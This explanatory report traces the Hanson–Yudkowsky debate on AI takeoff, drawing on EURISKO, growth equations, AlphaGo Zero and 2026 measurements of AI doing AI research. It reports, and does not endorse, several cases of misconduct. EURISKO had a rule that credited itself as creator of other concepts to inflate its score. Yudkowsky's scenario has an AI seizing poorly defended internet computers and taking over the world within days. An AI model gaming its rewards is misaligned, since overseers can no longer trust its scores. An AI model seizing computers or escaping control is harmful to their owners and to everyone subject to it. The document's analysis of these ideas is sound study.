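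After every 12 hours or so that EURISKO ran, Lenat removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. EURISKO produced all the innovative designs, but Lenat caught mistakes that would have wasted huge amounts of its time.

Lenat also acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game more than principles of naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat thought the program did well partly because few people had explored these rules, and because it had no common sense to steer it towards ordinary fleets.

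### Why EURISKO stalled

In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported novel designs for three-dimensional electronic devices from three experiments with EURISKO. But the program's ability to improve itself did not keep growing. Lenat had stored its main control code in a form it could edit, hoping it would make useful changes. The changes always caused bugs, which he blamed on the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. In terms of Yudkowsky's scale, EURISKO could change its methods of discovery but not the processing that ran them.

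Changing rules also took a lot of effort. EURISKO could test a new concept directly, but to judge a new rule it might have to use the rule to create a dozen concepts and test each one, which Lenat estimated took about ten times as much work.

Some new rules raised their scores without doing anything useful. Johnson described one that found the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator, which kept raising its score until Lenat noticed.

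Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked the general kind of knowledge he called insight. It changed its rules at random or by following other simple rules, so it searched slowly even though it could change almost anything. Lenat drew a different conclusion. Because each new subject needed many concepts and starting rules entered by hand, according to LessWrong, he began Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky thought this was a waste of Lenat's life. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had not explained what was wrong with it. If Lenat was right, EURISKO needed many small pieces of knowledge, as Hanson thought most tools do.

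Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, suggested another explanation after rebuilding parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT. He argued that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use the concepts it produces to produce more. The rule that took AM from lists to numbers worked only once, because it could do nothing further with the simple objects it had created. Lenat also named these objects "Numbers" himself, which supplied part of their meaning. Haase's condition is close to requiring a high enough k, but it gives a programmer something specific to check.

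For decades other researchers could not examine EURISKO, because Lenat did not release its code and said he had not kept a copy. After his death in 2023, enthusiasts found his files, including AM, EURISKO and files for Traveller, in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computer, as *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts. A user called seveno4 then got EURISKO running, with almost no changes, on a revived version of its original programming system. seveno4's instructions, *EURISKO*, explain how to start the program but don't report what it discovers. The files come from Lenat's time at Stanford, and he ran the Traveller battles on Xerox machines, so this may not be exactly the program that won. Even so, researchers could now run it without removing its bad rules each morning and see how quickly it stalls.

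### What the two failures show

Engelbart's case supports Hanson's claim that vision, skill and an early start don't let a small team get far ahead of the rest of the world when most of its progress comes from outside. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought a takeoff would need a machine that does most of the work itself. People did nearly all the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory, so his case can't show how such a machine would behave. It also can't show whether secrecy could have preserved a lead, because Engelbart never tried to keep his inventions secret.

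EURISKO is more awkward for Yudkowsky, because he called it more recursive, in an important sense, than either people or natural selection, yet it stopped producing new ideas. So a program's ability to change its own rules does not by itself produce a takeoff, as he had already accepted in June. He attributed the failure to a lack of insight, but he did so after the fact and had no way to measure insight, so the same explanation could be given for any program that stalls.

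Hanson can't infer much from EURISKO either. Suppose that under one theory, machines take off abruptly once they are clever enough, and a program as simple as EURISKO has a 99% chance of stalling. Under a rival theory, no machine ever takes off, and the chance of a stall is 99.9%. EURISKO's stall then raises the odds of the rival theory over the first by only about 1%. A hundred similar failures would shift the odds by a factor of about 2.5 if they were independent.

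### Can anyone test a threshold theory?

A theory that allows both a fizzle below the threshold and an explosion above it can still be testable. Fermi could test his because k can be measured before it reaches 1. When stray neutrons steadily enter a pile with k below 1, the radiation levels off at an intensity proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − k). The intensity is twice as high at k = 0.98 as at 0.96, and twice as high again at 0.99. So physicists can add layers, watch the radiation rise and work out roughly when k will reach 1.

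Lenat's work each morning resembles those stray neutrons, because he kept adding judgment from outside and EURISKO multiplied it. To estimate k for such a program, a researcher would have to separate what the program achieves by itself from what its programmer adds.

Lenat reported that he gave EURISKO 50 heuristics for mathematics and that it found 11 valuable new ones, or 0.22 for each one it started with. As a very crude estimate, if the new ones had been equally productive, EURISKO would have found about three more before stopping. The true figure could be higher, since the program might have found more with more time, or lower, since Lenat's more general rules also helped.

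AM provides a clearer sign, because its hit rate fell as it ran. When ideas run out this way, k may not stay above 1. Suppose k starts at 1.5 and falls by 10% with each round of improvement. The rounds grow to only about 2.7 times their original size before k drops below 1 in the fifth round, and from then on they shrink. Someone who measured k only at the beginning would have predicted an explosion.

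A fair test would therefore need several measurements of k as systems become more capable. A steady rise towards 1 while people did less and less of the work would support Yudkowsky's theory, and a flat or falling k would weaken it. In November 2008 he predicted a sudden change when AIs become able to do "AI theory itself", but he didn't explain how anyone would recognize that ability beforehand. Developers whose AI systems now do some AI research could try to measure it.

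## Self-improving AI: the prediction and the record to 2026

By 2026 AI companies were reporting how much of their own research their models did, and economists were trying to work out whether this help was enough to make AI progress speed itself up. In 2008 Yudkowsky had roughly described what to expect if it was.

### What Yudkowsky predicted

He made the prediction in *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, two posts from early December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book. He thought an AI would probably at some point become far cleverer than anything else on Earth, and would quickly make technical advances that would take people decades. He expected these to include molecular machinery, which the AI might begin to build by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory that delivers in 72 hours.

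Yudkowsky argued that the shape of a progress curve depends on who does the research. Computer chips had improved on a steady schedule while the engineers' brains did not get faster. He thought it would be very odd if chips kept that schedule once computers were doing the engineering.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an example that the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computers take two years to double in speed, and the engineers who improve them are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling the engineers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord does not expect this to happen, since chips get harder to improve and new ones take time to manufacture.

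In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky added that an AI might also jump ahead without redesigning itself, by suddenly gaining far more computing power. He had written in November that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

He did not count every gain as feedback. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, also from December 2008, he imagined a friend who buys one $100 bond and claims that his income now feeds back on itself. The bond pays the same interest however much he earns later. Buying a $100 bond every year doesn't change much, because if he found $10,000, he would still invest only $100 that year. If he instead invests half of any money he finds, the $10,000 adds $5,000 to his savings, and the interest on that adds more.

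Hanson was not convinced that this made AI special. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed "recursivity" as a factor in how far one competitor pulls ahead, and Hanson had replied that he wasn't sure he understood it. He didn't see why AIs would build on their own gains more than a human team with good tools does.

### The feedback equation

If Yudkowsky's wheelbarrow starts 1 metre from a wall and moves away at a constant 1 metre a second, it is 11 metres from the wall after ten seconds. If its speed in metres per second instead always equals its distance from the wall in metres, it is about 22,000 metres away after ten seconds.

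For an AI, ability takes the place of distance. Call it I, and let the speed at which it rises depend on I raised to some power r:

dI/dt = I<sup>r</sup>

The exponent r combines two effects. A more able AI searches faster, which raises r, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, which lowers it. If r is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. The table shows what happens to an AI that starts at I = 1.

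| r | Ability at t = 1.9 | Time to reach 1,000 | Further time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 61 | 1,937 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.1 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 400 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

When r = 1.5, the solution is I = 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2. At t = 1, I has reached only 4 for this AI, compared with 2.7 for the one with r = 1, so the difference is easy to miss until late.

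Yudkowsky argued that a smooth takeoff requires r to stay very close to 1, because otherwise the process peters out or explodes. He thought diminishing returns were unlikely to balance the AI's growing ability that exactly.

The table supports him for very large increases in ability, but less so for smaller ones. A thousandfold increase takes 10 units of time with r at 0.9 and 5 units with r at 1.1, and both would look fairly smooth. The length of a unit also depends on how fast the AI is improving at the start. If its ability is rising by 10% a year, one unit is ten years, and even with r at 1.5 the explosion is twenty years away. An r above 1 therefore makes an abrupt takeoff possible but does not guarantee it.

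Ord gave another reason to doubt that the keyhole is so narrow. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time. Even with large gains per round, ability can't become infinite by any date unless the rounds get shorter without limit, which Ord thought highly unlikely. If the rounds reach a minimum length and each multiplies ability by the same amount, growth settles at a steady exponential rate without any coincidence. Ord expected something like this, with growth speeding up as machines replaced people in the process, then holding at a faster steady rate, and finally leveling off. The steady rate still depends on the assumption that each round gives the same percentage gain. It also wouldn't necessarily be safe or easy to manage, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

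He also pointed out that how fast ability seems to grow depends on how it is measured. If a chess program's odds of beating a certain opponent double every year, its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, gains about 120 points a year, because Elo rises with the logarithm of those odds. The same progress gives an r of 1 when measured in odds and 0 when measured in Elo. Ord showed that switching to a logarithm affects whether a graph of progress appears to speed up, but not whether the process reaches infinity in a finite time.

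### Easy gains and small gains

Hanson thought that people make the easy improvements first, which in the equation means that r falls as ability rises. Growth in ability might speed up at first, then slow as the easy gains run out, much like the storms of mutual improvement in his UberTool post. He also thought that most improvements are small, so there is probably no single insight that would suddenly raise r.

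Some good evidence for this comes from a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied the contest's record. The Decoder reported that contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, or about 4% per step. METR estimated very roughly that each 1% gain took 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR then let six AI models work on a highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions.

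Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot is useful for the apples it can reach, but it can pick them only once. AI may therefore produce a burst of progress each time a new model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that job's computing needs to zero, the total would fall only by half. Some jobs can also be improved only so far. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its theoretical best speed can at most double in speed. These limits would produce what the paper calls "growth spurts", unless AI also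 learned to improve the job that was limiting progress.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a real case of very rapid improvement, the Go program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built an earlier program, AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

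Yudkowsky thought this favored his side of the 2008 debate. As he understood Hanson, an AI's design mattered less than the knowledge it had accumulated and the specialized parts that many companies would supply. A single laboratory, DeepMind, had thrown away centuries of human knowledge about Go and simplified its program's design, and the program had become stronger. He also pointed out that in about two years Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human. None had redesigned itself, so he concluded that even something that looks like "foom" doesn't require self-improvement.

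Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that did particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, far better than people. He said that no collection of such tools had come close to human-level general intelligence. He praised AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed, or close to the last.

Go was also an unusually suitable problem. The rules are fixed, the winner is always clear, and the program could easily play millions of practice games against itself. A laboratory that wants a better medicine or a better AI can't practice this way.

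AlphaGo Zero contained a feedback loop. A stronger network made the program's search for good moves more accurate, and training on those moves made the network stronger. The program improved very quickly for a day or two and then much more slowly. DeepMind got a stronger version by using a larger network and training it for 40 days. The early speed resembled Yudkowsky's prediction, but the improvement leveled off, as Hanson would have expected.

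In late 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that self-improving systems such as science already exist, and that bottlenecks keep their progress roughly steady. He also argued that intelligence is always specialized for a particular environment. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human brains still work on the Moon, where none of our ancestors lived, because the Moon has enough in common with Earth for people to keep learning from experience. This is a good answer to the claim about specialization. Economists later tried to measure how much the bottlenecks matter.

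### A route that neither man expected

In 2008 Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand. Yudkowsky particularly disliked the idea of building an intelligence without understanding it. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post from that December, he criticized someone who had asked whether he used neural networks and praised them for solving problems in ways nobody understands.

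The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks of this kind. Developers start with a network whose billions of numerical settings are nearly random and train it to predict huge amounts of text. They then train it further on tasks where they can reward good answers. They can read the training program, but they understand little of what the trained settings represent.

In Yudkowsky's story, an AI improves itself by reading its own source code and rewriting its own thinking. A present-day AI can't read its settings as if they were a program, so it mostly helps to write training code, prepare data and run experiments for its successor. Ord estimated that one round of improvement can take seconds for the software around a model, but takes months for the main training run and decades for the machines that make the most advanced chips. He expected the fastest kinds of improvement to stop producing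 gains quickly if nothing else improved, because they affect only a tiny part of what makes an AI better at research.

The new route also offers some support for each man's view. One general method has produced systems that can write code, translate and answer medical questions, much as Yudkowsky would expect if general ability matters more than specialized parts. But these systems first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters most.

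A large share of the progress also came from outside the AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If both figures are right, algorithms accounted for a little over two-fifths of the combined gain, and the rest came from buying more and better chips. An AI that improves only algorithms is in a better position than Engelbart, but it controls only part of what drives its progress.

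### Estimates of the return to AI research

Charles Jones's formula for research, in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, leads to an estimate of r. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems do the research, doubling A allows the same computers to run twice as many of them. Ord, describing a model by Davidson and others, shows that with a fixed number of computers this gives:

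r = 1 + λ − β

λ measures how much doubling the number of researchers speeds up research. It is 1 if they never duplicate each other's work, and less than 1 if they do. So r is above 1 if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually publish the ratio λ ÷ β, which this report calls the return to research. Some papers call this ratio r, but r has a different meaning here. A return of 2 means that doubling total research effort doubles efficiency twice.

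Bloom and his colleagues' measurements give a β of about 3 for the US economy. With λ at 1, the return is about one-third and r is −1. If an AI got harder to improve as quickly as the whole economy does, its improvement would soon slow almost to a halt.

Software looks more promising. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, assumed that the return for AI software was probably between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion in AI software would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

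Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler method. If growth has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments had each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They also list an estimate that efficiency has improved tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1 if effort had still only tripled.

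The published middle estimates of r are close to 1, where a small error changes the prediction from a fizzle to an explosion. Ord showed that even a precise estimate would settle little, because r can change later. A measured value above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion only over the range where it was measured.

### Will computing power hold AI researchers back?

These estimates assume that a laboratory with more AI researchers gets proportionately more research done, but researchers also need computers for their experiments. In 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of computers stays the same, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

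How much adding researchers speeds up AI research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that researchers and computers each account for half of a laboratory's research spending, and measure both relative to their starting levels. If thinking can replace experiments fairly well, research output might be the square root of researchers times computers. Ten thousand times as many researchers with the same computers would then produce 100 times as much research. If every idea needs fixed amounts of both thinking and computing time, output might instead be 2 ÷ (1/researchers + 1/computers). Adding researchers without adding computers could then at most double output.

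In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether computers and researchers can replace each other in AI research. One version of their analysis suggested that they can. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, suggested that they cannot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

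Davidson has argued that AI researchers would find ways around the shortage, for example by running smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. The main evidence against this is that many algorithmic improvements have worked much better in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case by setting a model's ability equal to min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the model's ability, but raising it further to a million adds nothing until the laboratory has more computers. They also suggest another explanation for the evidence, which is that developers had been getting more computers every year and so had little reason to look for improvements that worked without them.

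Companies that sell better AI can also buy more chips, which strengthens the loop. But the loop is then slower because it runs through chip factories, power companies and investors. It looks more like Hanson's picture of a whole economy growing together than like a single machine rewriting itself.

### How much research AI was doing

In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude did. The index used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

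Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 (AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, but none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

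Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the company was measuring itself with its own product. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and they could check the ratings.

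Leading 26% of the work is also different from speeding up all of it by 26%. If those tasks used to take 26% of the time and now take none, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 1.35 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into the same problem. As Claude wrote more code, the time people needed to review it became the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

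Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also said that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as before 2025. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed with low confidence that the true labor speed-up was about 1.55 times.

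People's reports of their own productivity may be unreliable. In a controlled trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than the ones available in 2026, so the result is better evidence about self-reports than about current AI. In its 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also criticized the company's reliance on a small staff survey. METR concluded that the report had not adequately supported its case about automated research, partly because AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

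Anthropic has also compared Claude with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, while the Claude models from 2025 did so about half the time. Choosing experiments is closer than writing code to the ability Yudkowsky had in mind, because it is part of the search itself.

At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used by coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got early access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but spending on agents can grow faster than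 the research they produce.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to combine this evidence into one test. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to a complete explosion. They asked instead whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no additional people or computers from outside. The answer is yes if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

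- The return to research, which they took to be 1.
- The percentage by which research effort rises when AI ability rises by 1%.
- The percentage by which AI ability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, which they took to be about 6.5.

The product works much like the reproduction factor in Fermi's reactor. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They defined ability so that its natural logarithm rises by about 1 with each point on the index, which is why the third number is so large. Their condition then requires each additional point to raise research effort by at least 15%.

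Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If the first model gave no speed-up and the second a fourfold one, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching 15% a point would have required a speed-up of almost twelvefold. The same arithmetic works for the other estimates if they apply to the same 16 points:

| Estimated speed-up from AI | Source | Gain per index point |
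|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 9% |
| More than 2 times | Kwa | More than 4% |
| 1.55 times | Redwood Research | About 3% |

On these figures, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The economists thought even 9% was too high, because staff probably exaggerated and because labor is only part of what research needs. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has improved tenfold a year, the return is 2.1 and each point needs to add only about 7%. Anthropic would then be above the threshold by the staff survey's estimate, but still below it by Kwa's minimum or Redwood's guess.

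The average also hides any recent change in the gain per point. A slight improvement adds little to research when a model can barely help, but it might add a great deal when the model can do most of a project. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a METR note (2026) that their calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They had considered several reasons an acceleration might fade, but did not find the evidence for any of those reasons overwhelming.

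Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow, because it needs only the abilities that help AI research. AI could get much better at work whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at running a business or understanding a patient. Progress on those other tasks would depend on how far the gains carried over.

### Has progress sped up?

If AI had begun to strongly speed up its own development, progress should have accelerated as AI did more of the research. In September 2026 Epoch found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is slightly above the trend, but the difference is small given that scores shift a little between editions of the index. Epoch also found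 that scores grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI doing AI research is unlikely to have caused that earlier speed-up, because it began almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own progress. Its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The report was released five days after the index that credited Claude with leading 26% of the work. In a September 2026 article, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

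This evidence counts against a strong loop before September 2026, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. The score may have been steady because AI contributed more while each further gain became harder. If so, progress would have slowed without AI's help. A loop that has only just begun is also hard to detect with an index. The share of work that Claude led went from almost nothing to 26% in six months, and a new model takes months to train.

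Experts disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Some participants expected a dramatic acceleration, while others regarded AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software. In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts can all be reasonable, because an AI could build its successor without help and still take about as long as people do now.

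## Whether the transitions form one series

Anyone who uses history to forecast AI assumes that the coming event will resemble certain earlier ones. Hanson put the next speed-up in a series with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought that only the origin of life would compare with a self-improving AI in scale, and that even this comparison offered no trend to extrapolate.

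The word "transition" makes these events sound more alike than they may be. The table leaves out the word and lists only the facts of each case.

| Case | What changed | How long the change took | Share of one doubling at the old rate | Could others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replicators | Cumulative search began | Unknown | Nothing had been doubling | No |
| Sex | How selection searches | Unknown | Unknown | Only by inheriting it |
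| Human brains and language | A new searcher whose knowledge builds up | About three million years | About a tenth | No |
| Farming | More people searching, and later specialists | A few thousand years | About 1% | Partly |
| Industry | How people search, or what was profitable to invent | A few centuries | About a third | Yes, within decades |

The times for farming and industry come from Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article. The shares are calculated by taking "a few" as three and using the doubling times in his growth model. The row for humans covers the period in which hominid brains grew fastest.

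Hanson pointed out in the article that each switch took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The three rows with figures fit this pattern, but it follows almost automatically from the size of the speed-ups. If a new way of life starts at a thousandth the size of the old economy and grows 250 times as fast, it catches up after about ten of its own doublings, which take about 4% of the old economy's doubling time. The suddenness is therefore not separate evidence that the transitions form a series.

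The causes don't form a series either. Only replicators and humans introduced a new kind of searcher, while farming mainly added more of an existing kind. The last column does show a trend toward changes that were easier to copy, and Hanson based an important part of his forecast on it.

### Inside views and outside views

Hanson began his June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias with a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster taking an inside view studies the plan, the obstacles and how events might unfold, while one taking an outside view looks up how similar cases turned out. For example, a couple taking an inside view of their kitchen renovation might add up the steps and expect to finish in six weeks, although their neighbors' renovations all took twelve.

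Hanson thought people preferred inside views partly because they could use them to show off what they know. When reminded that outside views work better, people explain why their own case is an exception, as investors did with internet companies in the 1990s. He expected to hear the same excuses about AI.

In *The Weak Inside View*, from November 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the right method depends on the problem:

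- If each piece of a problem behaves predictably, use a strong inside view. Engineers can calculate a Moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one.
- If the problem is one of many with similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic, use the outside view.
- If the causes themselves have changed, use a weak inside view. Work out what the new causes would do, and draw only loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side.

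By this rule, he would not have bet in 2008 against someone who extended the trend in computer chips to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He objected only to extending the trend past the point where much faster minds took over the design work.

He also admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case in which a weak inside view had competed with a trend. The atomic bomb may be close to one. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite, which nobody could have predicted from the history of explosives. But they were working from measurements of uranium, so their case is more like that of the rocket engineers.

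Yudkowsky's rule is sensible, but a forecaster has to decide whether a case is new before using it, which is what he and Hanson disagreed about. The rule also doesn't distinguish their views on chips, since Hanson expected growth to speed up too. Hanson wasn't committed to his own series either, since he thought it might well fail to continue.

### Hanson's hammer

Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's contrast between deep causes and surface analogies. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, included in his book with Yudkowsky, he used a hammer as an example. How hard it hits depends on its length and the weight of its head, among other things, while whether it would look good on a wall depends on its texture and color. A mask with a similar texture and color is a good comparison when decorating a wall but useless when choosing a tool. He concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that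 the right features to consider depend on the question.

Yudkowsky replied the next day by asking where the categories come from. You could predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because he is human and other humans have died from it, or you could predict it from how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles, without ever having seen a person drink it. He also corrected one of Hanson's examples. Hanson had said that a tool's volume and weight determine the cost of carrying it, but a thin ten-foot pin has little volume and is awkward to pack. You can tell that shape matters too by imagining packing the pin, so even the choice of features depends on an understanding of causes.

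He applied this to Hanson's use of the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and AI. He wrote that using one word for all four "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He asked whether sudden speed-ups in growth were really the basis for the grouping.

Hanson answered that his ideas came from research on economic growth and that thousands of economists had tested them over decades. He thought they applied to a self-improving AI because its total capacity, like an economy's, would depend mainly on what it knew. This is a good reason to use the economists' tools, but they tested those tools on economies in which people did the research, so their work can't show that an AI's growth would fall within the range of past speed-ups.

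In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with only two other huge changes in how optimization works. The choice of class largely determines the forecast. A forecaster who compares AI with farming and industry will expect many groups to share in faster growth, whereas one who compares it with the first replicators will expect a single line to displace everything else. Neither class has enough members for useful statistics.

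### Faster, sudden and local

People in the debate often treated three predictions as one: that total growth will speed up, that the change will be sudden, and that one project will gain nearly everything. Hanson accepted the first two. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he considered a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, in proportion to the growth rates involved. He estimated that within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, the world economy would be doubling every year, and that two years later it might have grown a million-fold. A transition like the one to farming would be more sudden still.

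This can happen even if machines improve steadily. Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The jobs that people do much better than machines are on high ground, and machines take over a job when the water reaches it. If many jobs lie on a wide plateau, the sea can rise at a steady rate for decades and then flood them nearly all at once. He expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were copies of human brains, because these would be about as good as people at most jobs. The AI systems of 2026 are much better at some jobs than at others, so they may take over jobs more gradually.

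Hanson did not accept that one project would gain nearly everything. In November 2008, before Yudkowsky had set out his whole argument, Hanson tried to write it for him. In Hanson's version, a machine can change more of itself than a person can, so its intelligence grows faster. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes a larger one, so a single computer could go from less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky replied with his own version, based on folding the graph of past optimization in on itself.

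The argument that fast growth leads to overtaking is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that nobody else learns to grow as fast. If a project with a millionth of the world's capacity doubles every month while the rest of the world doubles every 15 years, it catches up in about 20 months. But if equally equipped rivals copied every improvement two months late, they would stay two doublings behind, and the project would be four times as large as each of them. Whether a takeoff is local therefore depends on how quickly improvements spread.

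### Did each transition leave the winners less far ahead?

Hanson thought that the winners' advantage had shrunk with each transition. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their rivals. Hanson attributed this decline mainly to information leakage, which had increased as people shared more standards. For example, a workshop can more easily use a rival's new part if both build the same kind of machine.

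*Friendliness Factors* lists 15 things that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A competitor gains more if a few crucial choices determine success, or if it can easily seize and defend something valuable. It gains less if information leaks, or if it buys supplies from others, because its suppliers then benefit too. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list, but added that competitors with very different designs have less use for each other's improvements. He also thought that AI projects with conflicting values would share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists.

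The Industrial Revolution was Hanson's main example of interdependence. Britain started it but gained only a small advantage over the rest of Western Europe, which copied it, while Western Europe gained a much larger advantage over outsiders. He concluded on Overcoming Bias that the next transition should produce "only a moderate amount of inequality", not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

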